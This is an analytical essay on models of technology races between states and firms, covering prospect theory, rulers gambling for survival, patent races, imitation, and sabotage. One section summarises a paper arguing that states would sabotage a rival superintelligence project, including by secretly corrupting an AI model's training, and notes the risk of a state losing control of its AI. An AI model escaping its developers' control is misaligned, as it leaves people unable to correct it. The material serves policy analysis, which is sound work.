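People may also gamble when they are losing because they misjudge losses. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this in *prospect theory*, which they published in 1979. They asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, and 80% took the certain gain. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the gamble, although its average loss of 3,200 was larger than the certain loss of 3,000. According to the theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, often what they have now or had expected to have. They avoid risk when they see themselves as gaining and seek it when they see themselves as losing.

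Jeffrey Taliaferro's balance-of-risk theory applies this to great powers. Leaders who believe their country is losing power or prestige take risks to prevent the loss, and they persist with failing interventions in distant regions because they won't accept what they have already lost. In *Bad World*, Johnson and Tierney (2019) see such behaviour as part of a wider bias that makes bad news affect people more than good news. Their example is President George W. Bush, who sent tens of thousands of extra troops to Iraq when the war was going badly. They stress that people don't choose this bias and may not know they have it.

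The rulers in Downs and Rocke's model and in Goemans and Fey's calculate correctly and choose what is best for themselves. Prospect theory and the resurrection theory therefore disagree about a secure dictator whose country is falling behind. Prospect theory implies that the dictator may take excessive risks, because the country's decline feels like a loss. The resurrection theory gives this dictator no reason to gamble, but it does give one to an insecure ruler whose country is ahead, if a spectacular success would save the ruler's job. The remedies also differ. Johnson and Tierney recommend decision-making procedures that block the effects of misperception, but better procedures would only help a ruler who is gambling for resurrection to choose the best gamble.

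The two are hard to separate in practice, because rulers in trouble at home often govern countries in trouble abroad. Johnson and Tierney also use Germany in the First World War as a case study and explain it by bias. Psychology does not always predict more risk-taking, either. Tierney, in *The Iron Dice* (2024), argues that leaders facing bad outcomes tend to become fatalistic, especially in autocracies. Fatalism can lead to war if a ruler decides that fighting is inevitable and better now than later. It can also make a ruler passive, as when the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, failed to plan a coherent defence against the American attack in 2001.

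### Insecure rulers start fewer crises

If rulers who are likely to lose office gain by gambling, they should start more international crises. Chiozza and Goemans tested this with data on 1,505 rulers from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. The data have one observation per ruler per year, and the main analysis uses 7,776 of these observations.

A ruler's fear of losing office may lead to crises, but the causation may also run the other way, so a simple correlation could mislead. To address this, Chiozza and Goemans first estimated each ruler's risk of losing office from factors such as age, time in power, economic growth and regime type, and similarly estimated the risk of starting a crisis. They then used each estimate to help explain the other outcome.

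Chiozza and Goemans found the opposite of what the theory predicts. They estimate that an autocrat with a low risk of losing office has a 2.4% chance of starting a crisis in a given year, compared with 0.8% for one with a high risk. For democratic rulers, the figures are 2.8% and 0.9%. One explanation, which they take from earlier work by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson, is that secure rulers can risk starting a conflict because they would stay in office even if they lost.

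Insecure rulers started fewer crises even though they apparently had something to gain and little to lose. A typical autocrat at peace has a 6.8% chance of losing office in a year. The chance falls to 2.9% after a victory and is 5.8% after a defeat, which is no worse than at peace.

This is strong evidence against the claim that insecure rulers generally seek conflict. It is weaker evidence against Downs and Rocke, whose ruler is already losing a war and has to decide whether to stop. Chiozza and Goemans study only the start of crises and treat the decision to continue one as separate. They also examine each ruler separately, so they cannot account for the balance of forces between the two sides or show whether insecure rulers behave differently when their country is behind. Finally, they assume that a ruler's age affects crises only through the risk of losing office. If older rulers were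 more cautious for other reasons, the estimate would be biased.

The study also groups all ways of losing office together. In a later book, the same two scholars separate regular exits, such as losing an election, from forcible ones, such as a coup, and limit the gamble to rulers who face forcible removal. This fits Goemans's earlier argument about punishment. A prime minister about to lose an election can expect a comfortable retirement that losing a war could spoil, while a ruler who expects a coup may have no such retirement to lose. But scholars still disagree about democracies. In Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model (*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, 2025), democratic rulers are usually reluctant to enter disputes but gamble when their risk of removal is unusually high.

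### What would make a ruler gamble on technology

The argument applies to a technology race if the ruler's fate depends on the race, if the gamble can succeed while the ruler is still in office, and if a failed gamble would leave the ruler little worse off than losing the race. Continuing to race from behind is more like continuing a losing war than starting a crisis, so the findings of Chiozza and Goemans don't rule out applying the argument here.

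Falling behind in technology has rarely been enough to bring down a ruler. Stalin governed for four years while only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969, and Leonid Brezhnev stayed in power until he died in 1982. Citizens can see the casualties and lost territory from a failed war, but they may know almost nothing about a secret research programme, and if they judge by results, they have little evidence until the race is over. Even defeat in an international crisis did not on average raise a ruler's risk of removal, so a technological lag that leads to no confrontation should matter less.

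Trailing in a technology race would most resemble losing a war if the technology let the winner overthrow other governments. Losing could then be far more dangerous for rulers, because the foreign rival could remove them regardless of how their own citizens judged them. Rulers might believe in this threat well before anyone knew whether the technology made it possible.

Officials may also have more at stake than the ruler does, so even a secure dictator can give the people who run a programme a reason to gamble if he punishes failure harshly. Stalin's position did not depend on having a bomb in 1949, but the men who decided to sort the uranium blocks by hand could reasonably fear what he would do to them if the bomb was late.

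The original worked example shows how desperate a distant laggard's ruler must be to cut corners. Cutting corners gave the laggard a 1% chance of winning and a 15% chance of disaster, with an 84% chance that the rival won. Suppose the ruler cares only about staying in power and would certainly lose it in a disaster. The value to the ruler of a rival's win is then the chance of staying in power after it.

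| Ruler's chance of keeping power if the rival wins | Value of being careful | Value of cutting corners |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| 5% | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.010 |

The distant laggard's ruler gambles only if the chance of surviving a rival's win is below about 6%. A threat to the ruler's position can therefore make a distant laggard reckless, but only if the ruler is almost sure to lose power when a rival wins. The near laggard's ruler, who can raise the chance of winning from 5% to 25% by cutting corners, gambles at any chance of survival below 57%.

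The gamble must also succeed soon enough to help the ruler. German admirals promised to weaken Britain within months, before American troops could arrive, but a research programme may take ten years. If the yearly risks of removal that Chiozza and Goemans estimate for rulers at peace stayed constant, a typical autocrat would have about a 49% chance of lasting ten years and a typical democratic ruler about 16%. A ruler in serious danger would be less likely to last than either. The rulers with the strongest reason to gamble are therefore among the least likely to be in office when a long project succeeds. A programme close to completion would suit them better, which again suggests that the gamble is more likely in a state only slightly behind.

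Goemans and Fey's theory predicts that a desperate ruler will take risks, but those risks need not involve poor safety in the ruler's own laboratories. They mention massing troops for a breakthrough while leaving another part of the front exposed, and starting a limited war that might grow into a larger one. They also suggest that the theory may help explain Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. If a state is far behind, and cutting corners gives its ruler a 1% chance of saving the regime while sabotaging the leading state's programme gives a 3% chance, the ruler will choose sabotage.

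When citizens judge rulers by results, safety could suffer even if no ruler is desperate. If cutting corners carries a 15% chance of disaster, then 85% of the time citizens see only that the programme moved quickly. If a government takes every precaution and loses the race, they see the loss and no success to offset it. This is the problem Downs and Rocke describe, in which a ruler decides well but is blamed for the outcome. It gives states that are ahead in the race, as well as those behind, a reason to neglect safety.

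### Whether a shared disaster removes the cap

Limited liability works because someone else bears the worst losses. In the bank example, the depositors bore them, and at Kyshtym it was mostly the workers and prisoners who handled the uranium. But a shared disaster could kill the ruler too. A ruler who expected to survive losing power would then have more to lose from the gamble than from defeat.

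Goemans and Fey leave this difference out of their model, in which losing office is always worth 0, though they suggest an extension in which total defeat could bring a ruler a much worse fate than moderate defeat. In the worked example, suppose that staying in power is still worth 1 to the ruler and losing the race 0, but a disaster is worth −0.1. The distant laggard's gamble is then worth 0.01 − 0.15 × 0.1 = −0.005, so the ruler refuses it. The gamble stops being worthwhile once disaster is worse than defeat by more than about 0.07.

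The near laggard's ruler is much harder to deter. With defeat worth 0, being careful is worth 0.05, while cutting corners is worth 0.25 minus 15% of the extra harm from disaster. The ruler cuts corners unless disaster is worse than defeat by more than about 1.33, which is more than the whole value of being in power.

The risk of a shared disaster doesn't restore caution in a ruler who expects to be killed after losing the race and cares about nobody else, because that ruler's losses stay capped even if the accident would kill everyone. It also doesn't restore caution in a ruler who doesn't believe the disaster can happen. A credible offer of safe exile might restore it, because the ruler would then have something to lose. For the distant laggard, exile would need to be worth only a tenth as much as power. But the state making the offer might soon have a technology that let it break the promise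 without consequences.

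## The case that trailing states copy, wait or give up

In most race models that allow for disasters, the trailing state has a fixed budget and chooses only how careful to be. Real governments also choose whether to race at all. Those who expect a trailing state to be cautious make three separate arguments: a nearly lost race is not worth funding, copying is safer than inventing, and a state can often deal with a leader more cheaply than by running an unsafe programme of its own.

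### Giving up when the prize is out of reach

Economists developed the argument about cost in the 1980s while studying patent races, in which several firms pay for research and only the first to succeed gets the patent. In the simplest model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), two firms pay the same amount for each month of research. A firm's chance of success in any month rises with the time it has already spent. The prize is large enough that a firm researching alone would make money on average, but if both firms kept going until one succeeded, both would lose money on average.

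If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other gives up at once, even though its chance of winning would be almost as good. A firm loses money in the early months and accepts this only because later months are better. The early starter will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that it will never quit, so the late starter would have to quit while still losing money. Both firms can foresee this, so the late starter doesn't begin.

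The follower has a reason to compete only if it might overtake the leader. In another of their models, each firm must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period it can take one step or pay more to take two, and it doesn't learn what its rival did until the period ends. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two cost 15. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. The follower can draw level only by taking two steps while the leader takes one, which gives each an even chance of the prize. In equilibrium the leader takes one step only 30% of the time, so taking two steps is worth 0.3 × 50 − 15 = 0 to the follower. The follower gives up 80% of the time and takes two steps the other 20%.

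A follower two steps behind always gives up. At best it could pay 15 to get within one step of the leader, and that position is worth nothing on average. Doubling the prize doesn't change this, because the leader would also defend its lead harder. But two firms that are level both race hard once the finish is near enough.

Fudenberg and colleagues find that two things keep a follower in the race. One is the chance of making the preliminary breakthrough first, if the research has stages. The other is the delay before each firm learns of the other's progress. Halving that delay also halves the largest gap at which the follower still competes. A leader with good intelligence on its rivals can therefore discourage them sooner, and a laggard that can hide its work has more reason to continue.

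In other models from the period, the follower spends less than the leader but does not necessarily quit. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

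Adding a cost to the original worked example has a similar effect. The distant laggard got 0.20 by being careful, the same as it would get with no programme, because the rival wins either way. It should therefore close the programme if running it costs anything. The near laggard got 0.37 by cutting corners, so it carries on unless the programme costs more than 0.17. Even the distant laggard's most desperate ruler, whose gamble was worth 0.01, should give up if the programme costs more than 1% of the value of staying in power.

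In experiments, people seem to compete hardest in a close race, as the theory predicts, but to give up less readily than it predicts. In Zizzo's patent-race experiment, *Racing with uncertainty*, players mostly did not respond to the gap as Harris and Vickers predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were only moderately behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, do find that average effort is highest when players are level.

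The theory may also fit firms better than states. It assumes that the prize is too small to cover the cost of two programmes. For a state, the prize is how much better winning would be than losing, so it grows with enmity between the rivals. A government that expected a rival's victory to end its independence might think its own programme worth the cost even if the rival kept going, and in the simplest model neither side would then have a reason to quit.

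If falling behind discourages states, a trailing state should spend less as the gap widens, and the weakest states should have no programme at all. If it instead leads them to cut corners, they should keep spending but take fewer precautions. A shrinking budget doesn't prove that a state is being cautious, though. In the model in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), the follower invests less than the leader and is also more likely to choose the riskier line of research. A discouraged state is therefore certain to be harmless only once it has stopped, because until then it may be running a small programme that pursues research that is unlikely to succeed.

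### Following a path that someone has survived

A trailing state that stays in the race can let the leader find out what works and then copy it. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries that industrialised late could grow quickly by borrowing technology that others had paid to develop. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states to copy the strongest armies, because those that fail to do so put themselves in danger.

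*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists four advantages that companies gain by entering a market late. They can benefit from the pioneer's investments, and they can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A change in technology may give them a new way in, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt.

For safety, the laggard's most important advantage is that it can wait. Suppose any new design has a 15% chance of a hidden flaw that causes a shared disaster the first time someone builds it. If the leader and the laggard each build a different new design, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. If the laggard instead builds the leader's design, and only after the leader has built it without disaster, the chance stays at 15%, however little the laggard cares about safety.

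For this to describe a real race, four things have to be true:

- Coming second is worth something to the laggard.
- The laggard is able to copy what the leader has built.
- What was safe for the leader is safe for the laggard.
- The laggard stays behind, so that it always has a tested design to copy.

### Whether second place is worth having

A trailing state that wants only to overtake the leader has a reason not to copy it, because copying preserves the gap, as in Cabral's sailing race. Whether a state also values having the technology while still behind depends on the technology. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread, argues that even rudimentary nuclear weapons give a state enormous power. According to a review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a state can therefore invest in a nuclear programme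 gradually and still gain a significant capability. Battleships and aircraft carriers are worth less to a state that acquires them late.

The second state to get nuclear weapons could still deter the first. But if a technology let its first owner disarm every other state, an imitator would gain nothing by copying it later, and a trailing state that believed it was in such a race would have no reason to wait. People who disagree about whether trailing states will copy therefore disagree partly about how long the winner's advantage would last.

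### Whether a laggard can copy at all

Waltz thought states would copy military technology quickly. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that later research found copying to be much more complicated. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, because it is very hard to run the ship, launch and recover the aircraft, and coordinate both with the rest of a fleet.

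Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), go further and argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They compare two rising powers. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made earlier battleships obsolete. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters, although globalization and modern communications should have made copying easier. In an article for War on the Rocks, they explain that much of the know-how behind a new weapon is *tacit*, meaning that engineers learn it from experience and have never written it down. They cite a remark by the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and co-authors that such knowledge can hardly be stolen.

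Two cases are too few to tell how often imitation fails, and a stealth fighter is among the hardest things a state could try to copy. Horowitz expects purely military technologies, such as stealth, to spread slowly and those with commercial uses to spread much faster. Nineteenth-century armies, for example, gained only a brief advantage from railways because businesses everywhere were building them to move goods. Algorithms are software and spread easily once created, although poorer states may lack the computing power to create or use them.

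If Gilli and Gilli are right that copying is hard, there is less reason to think trailing states will be cautious. A state that can't copy has to do its own research without the leader's experience to guide it. It may give up, but if the gap is small and enmity is high, it is in the same position as the laggards that cut corners in the race models.

### Whether safety comes with the copy

A trailing state can obtain a design without learning how to use it safely. Drawings and captured machines show what a device does, but reveal much less about how its makers trained their staff, what they monitored and which near-accidents taught them to be careful. This knowledge is often tacit, and a government may also keep its accidents secret. Because it copied an American bomb, the Soviet Union didn't have to search for a workable design, but it still had to learn how to run a plutonium plant safely,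 as the radiation doses at Mayak show.

Even a perfect copy may not be safe, because the leader may have avoided disaster by luck. The earlier calculation assumed that a flaw would become apparent the first time anyone built the design. Suppose instead that a flawed design has a 15% chance of causing a disaster each year it is in use, and that the trailing state initially puts the chance of a flaw at 50%.

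| Years the leader has used the design safely | Chance that it has the flaw | Laggard's risk of disaster in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 46% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 38% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 16% | 2.5% |

A laggard learns a great deal from the leader's survival if it is ten years behind, but almost nothing if it is one year behind. Imitation therefore protects distant laggards better than near ones, although race models predict that near laggards will cut corners. A near laggard could compensate by waiting longer before using what it copied, but the delay would put it further behind.

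### What happens when the imitator draws level

A state that catches up by copying must then choose its next design itself, and it may have had little practice in judging whether a new design is safe. In most of these models, rivals also compete hardest when they are level. So a long record of careful copying is weak evidence of how a state will behave once it reaches the frontier.

A trailing state can catch up suddenly. The *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, which helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, applies the same reasoning to modern weapons. Copying American technology could let a rising power produce equipment faster and more cheaply, and perhaps eventually overtake the leader. But the website treats being behind as an opportunity that a state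 can waste, not as an advantage in itself.

The imitation and corner-cutting views differ most clearly on what a laggard does if the leader stops. A pure imitator soon runs out of tested designs to copy and has to slow down too. A laggard that cuts corners may keep racing, as the laggard does in the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh. It could also suffer a new kind of accident before the leader does, whereas an imitator should seldom be the first to suffer one.

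### Who adopts a weapon and what the others do

According to Horowitz's *adoption-capacity theory*, whether a state copies a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the military has to reorganise to use it. States that lack the money or the ability to reorganise do something else. Horowitz's dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, lists four responses to a rival's innovation: adopting it, countering it, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality.

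Carrier warfare required a lot of money and extensive reorganisation. Most naval powers left the competition, sided with the United States or looked for another way to oppose its navy. Far more of them chose submarines and anti-ship missiles, which can threaten a carrier, than tried to build carrier fleets. Nuclear weapons required money but little reorganisation. Even so, many states that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States and accepted the obligations that came with it instead of paying for a bomb.

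The need to reorganise can hold back a leader as well. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but initially used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships, which its admirals knew best. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike by itself. A trailing state in that position can overtake without hurrying, because the leader is slow to see what its own invention can do.

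Allying with the leader makes the leader's victory less harmful to a trailing state, which lowers enmity and reduces the temptation to cut corners. But a state can do this only if the leader would accept it as an ally and it trusts the leader to keep its promises, so the option is least available where enmity is highest.

Horowitz expects nuclear weapons to become cheaper to acquire as information spreads and more scientists gain experience with them. A state that can't afford a safe programme now may be able to afford one later, which gives it a reason to wait. The race models with fixed budgets leave this reason out.

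Adoption-capacity theory explains little about how carefully a state runs the programmes it adopts. A government that can only just afford a weapon may save money on precautions, as Brown says the managers at Mayak did. Unlike the corner-cutting view, the theory predicts that two equally desperate laggards will respond differently if only one has the money and organisation to adopt the technology. It also predicts that the one without them will look for allies or countermeasures, even if cutting corners would give it a small chance of winning.

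### Theft and sabotage as substitutes for haste

A laggard can also narrow the gap by stealing from the leader or slowing the leader down. Suppose the near laggard in the worked example stays careful in its own laboratories but sabotages the leader's programme, raising its chance of winning from 5% to 25%. If nobody retaliates, sabotage is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40, compared with 0.37 for cutting corners, because it gives the same chance of winning without adding any risk of disaster. If retaliation would be as bad as a disaster, sabotage is still better as long as the chance of retaliation is below 7.5%.

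*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would disable a rival's project if the rival tried to gain sole control of *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so they would have reason to act before the project was finished. The paper calls the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

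They describe increasingly drastic measures that a state could take. It would begin by spying on the project. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly corrupt the training of an AI model, so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' cooling or power supply, and finally bomb them. Defence would be difficult because missiles can hit data centres above ground, and building them underground could take three to five times as long, during which a rival could sabotage the site.

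Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states hold back from a reckless bid for dominance because they expect sabotage, not because they are naturally careful.

The historical precedents cited for the argument that laggards will choose sabotage fit it imperfectly, because in each case the target was the side that was behind. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. In the early 1960s the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had earlier proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. These cases show that governments can find sabotage attractive, but not that laggards will choose it, since a laggard that attacks a stronger state has more reason to fear retaliation.

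Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be left almost powerless if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that an argument can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is fairly plausible.

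Delaney doubts that China would attack, partly because China may expect to keep up by following closely or by stealing trained models. A state that expects imitation to work has little need for sabotage. Delaney suggests that Russia may have a stronger motive than China, because it can't otherwise compete. If that is right, sabotage should appeal most to states too far behind to copy but still strong enough to do damage.

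Theft is less risky than sabotage, since it leaves the leader's programme intact and may go unnoticed. But tacit knowledge is hard to steal. Gilli and Gilli told Gady (2019), in an interview for The Diplomat, that China would not be able to reach the top in military technology through theft. A state that steals may also still rush. The Soviet Union hurried in 1949 because it needed plutonium to use the design it had stolen.

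A laggard that steals from the leader can also make the race more dangerous, even if its own programme is careful. Theft narrows the gap, and in the model where both sides can see the gap, a narrower one makes the leader cut its own safety to stay ahead. Sabotage could have the opposite effect by making the leader slow down, or it could push the leader to hide its work and hurry.

If trailing states do steal from or sabotage the leader instead of rushing, their choices should depend on how well the leader protects its programme. When security is good, a state close behind loses an easier way to catch up and has more reason to cut corners, while a state far behind may drop out. The corner-cutting view gives no reason to expect either change, because it covers only what happens in the trailing state's own laboratories.

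## How far behind, and how bad losing would be

Most models that predict that the side behind will cut corners on safety assume that it never drops out of the race, and the patent-race models that predict that it will give up leave out disasters. A few models allow for both recklessness and restraint, so they can show which to expect for a given gap and level of enmity between the sides. Their results differ on whether a race is most dangerous when the sides are level, when one is just behind, or when one is far behind.

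### Deploying now or waiting to learn

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues model two states over many periods. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period it sees both states' levels and either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. Before the next period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

A state that deploys the most advanced version it can build runs the *full risk* of disaster, while one that deploys a version one level lower runs a smaller *partial risk*. A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race goes on. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and disaster is worth −1, where e is the enmity.

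The paper compares a *gap*, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, with a *tie*, with both at level 2. At level 1, the laggard can deploy only the simplest version, and only at full risk, while at level 2 it can deploy something equally capable at partial risk.

The result, Proposition 2 in the paper, depends on *low-tech performance*, written here as p. This is the chance that deploying the simplest version ends the race, whether by victory or by disaster. If δ₁ is the partial risk and τ is a threshold that depends on the other settings, then:

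- when e × p is above τ, a gap is more dangerous than a tie;
- when e × p is between 2δ₁ and τ, a tie is more dangerous than a gap;
- when e × p is 2δ₁ or less, there is no danger, because both states wait until one of them reaches level 3.

The proposition holds if the partial risk is low, the full risk is intermediate, and states learn either slowly enough or quickly enough.

The limit is 2δ₁ because the two states are tied. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −e/2. A state that deploys the safer version ends the race with probability p. This reduces its expected loss from defeat by p × e/2 but adds an expected loss of δ₁ from disaster, so the state gains only if e × p is above 2δ₁.

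The higher threshold comes from the laggard. If the laggard will almost certainly lose by waiting, then waiting is worth about −e. Deploying avoids p × e of that loss but exposes the laggard to the full risk, so the threshold is close to the full risk. This is the rule from the original worked example, rearranged.

In one of the paper's examples, the full risk is 0.11, the partial risk is 0.01, and each state has a 1% chance of learning in each period. If low-tech performance is 0.14, a laggard that deploys has an 11% chance of disaster, a 3% chance of winning, and an 86% chance of achieving nothing. Solving the model with these numbers gives a threshold of about 0.11, which the laggard crosses at an enmity of 0.79.

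| Enmity | e × p | What the laggard does | Chance of disaster, starting from a gap | Chance of disaster, starting from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.50 | 0.070 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.126 | Deploys | 41% | 6.8% |

In the second row the leader waits too, so disaster can happen only if the laggard catches up first. In the third row the leader deploys the safer version, and then a gap is almost exactly as dangerous as a tie. The large difference is in the last row, where the laggard accepts a chance of disaster nearly four times its chance of winning.

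### Frustrated but capable

In this model, a laggard is dangerous only if enmity is high and its technology might work. If the laggard's chance of winning with the simplest version falls from 3% to 1%, it deploys only once enmity reaches 0.94. If the chance falls to 0.3%, it waits at any enmity below 1. Stafford and colleagues compare the race to one on a running track, where runners who are neck and neck won't cheat if the referee might catch them, those a little behind know they can win only by cutting the corner, and those far behind give up.

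A laggard with no hope of winning also worries the leader less. When a capable laggard starts to gamble, the leader may take more risk too, because winning would end the race before the laggard could cause a disaster. If both states deploy, the more advanced version takes effect first, so the leader has a reason to use its most advanced version even at full risk. The leader doesn't go that far with the values in the table, but it does with some others.

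This motive disappears if an accident harms only the state that caused it. The comparison between a gap and a tie still holds in that version of the model, because the laggard still has its own reason to gamble. It also holds with more than two states. With three, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader when enmity and low-tech performance are in a middle range.

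Making the technology safer can bring a cautious laggard back into the race, through the risk compensation mentioned earlier. In another of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys at full risk if that risk is above about 20%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits until it catches up. Below 17%, both states deploy the most advanced version they have at every stage. Reducing the full risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

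The model probably understates the danger in one respect. When there are several equilibria, the reported risk is always that of the safest one, and real governments may not coordinate on it. The model also leaves out research costs, so a laggard can wait forever for free and never has to decide whether to quit. The gap is always one level, so the model represents how far behind a laggard is mainly by how well the laggard's simplest version works.

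### When the side behind can quit

Stafford and colleagues expect that if a laggard could give up, effort and corner-cutting would both peak around the point where it was about to quit. Liu models a race that has such a point. Both sides pay a running cost, and each chooses between a safe route with steady progress and a risky one with variable progress. In the basic version, only the side in front can win.

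If both sides took the safe route, the gap would never change and the follower would keep spending resources on a race it couldn't win. The follower therefore takes any gamble, however poor, and quits once the gap passes a limit.

That limit depends first on the ratio of the prize to the running cost, with the prize given more weight if the leader is likely to succeed soon. If the risky route is as fast on average as the safe one, Liu's equations imply that raising this ratio from 2 to 4 moves the limit 73% further out, and raising it from 2 to 10 moves it to 2.8 times the original distance. The prize grows with enmity between the rivals, so a government that dreads losing would keep gambling from further behind.

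The worse the risky route is, the smaller the gap at which the follower quits. If the risky route's progress doesn't vary, the follower quits as soon as it falls behind, as in the simplest patent race. A faster rate of success has a mixed effect, because it makes the race more valuable but leaves the follower less time to catch up.

When the follower is close to quitting, the leader has little to lose by taking a risky route that is somewhat faster. A lucky step would make the follower quit and secure the prize, and an unlucky one would still leave the leader comfortably ahead. If the risky route is much faster, both sides take it throughout the race.

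In Liu's model, the follower's gamble endangers nobody else. If the risky route could also cause a disaster that the follower thought worse than quitting, the follower would quit sooner, because it is already indifferent between staying and leaving at the point where it would otherwise quit.

### A laggard that races from any distance

Roussel and colleagues give each state a single choice between racing and pausing, and neither state can quit. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of disaster. Pausing makes it slower, but there is no such risk if it wins.

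Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −1, which is an enmity of 0.5 on the scale used so far. Suppose also that luck plays a fairly small part. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | What the states do | Laggard's actual chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Both race | 50% | 15% |
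| 0.2 | 88% | Both race | 12% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 95% | Leader pauses, laggard races | 18% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 99% | Leader pauses, laggard races | 3% | 0.4% |

The last two rows show the Subversion case described earlier. The leader starts to pause at a gap of about 0.22, when it is far enough ahead to give up some speed and still probably win. The laggard's chance of winning jumps at that point, but the overall danger drops because a disaster can now happen only if the reckless laggard wins.

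The laggard races however far behind it is, and a wider gap makes it harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has paused, a rival level with it will also pause when enmity is below about 0.39, but a very distant rival will pause only when enmity is below about 0.19. Racing multiplies a distant laggard's tiny chance of winning by about 4.5, but it less than doubles the chance of a state that is level with its rival.

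This contradicts *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which the hopeless laggard waits, because the two models differ on whether a failed attempt can be dangerous. In Stafford and colleagues' example, a distant laggard that deploys has an 11% chance of disaster even if it has almost no chance of winning. For Roussel and colleagues, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a laggard that almost never wins loses little by racing and poses little danger to others.

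Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision and assume that both states consider a disaster equally bad. They suggest that if the race unfolded over time, a state might pause at first, then hurry once it valued further safety work less than getting ahead of its rival. They also point out that the losing state might still build the technology after the race, in which case the safety of its version would matter too.

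### Leaders that slow down

If the leader can slow down and speed up again, its choice may depend on the gap in the opposite way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the follower always develops at full speed, Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader's choice depends on the *effective hazard*, a single number that measures how dangerous racing is. In one numerical example, neither firm can sustain a slowdown if the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms may race or both may end up keeping to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

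In the earlier example, the leader is more willing to slow down for a close follower than for a distant one. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, while slowing down is worth 0.370 if it expects both firms to keep to a safe pace once they are level. With a larger lead, it would have to wait longer and give up more profit. Beyond a gap of about 0.29, it would rather race permanently than start waiting.

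In this model, stronger rivalry, meaning that each firm's progress hurts the other more, also lets firms sustain a joint slowdown at a lower level of danger if the hazard is constant. This is because two firms that are level gain little from racing if each one's progress cancels much of the other's. But racing remains an equilibrium over the same range as before, so stronger rivalry makes restraint possible without making it certain. A delay between building a new model and deploying it makes restraint harder, since a firm can gain a lead before its rival sees anything.

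*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that start level and cannot resume development once they stop. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, and the danger ends when the last firm stops. Each firm is most eager to continue when its rival is level with it, because a little progress then wins the most business. With one set of the paper's values, two firms that stay level stop after 3.5 units of development, when the chance of disaster has reached 78%. A firm whose rival never made any progress would stop after 1.9 units, when the chance was 44%.

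When a small lead captures most of the profits, the firm that is behind may get discouraged and stop early. The other firm continues but stops sooner than two evenly matched firms would have, which makes everyone safer. This requires firms to notice quickly when a rival stops. If they notice slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

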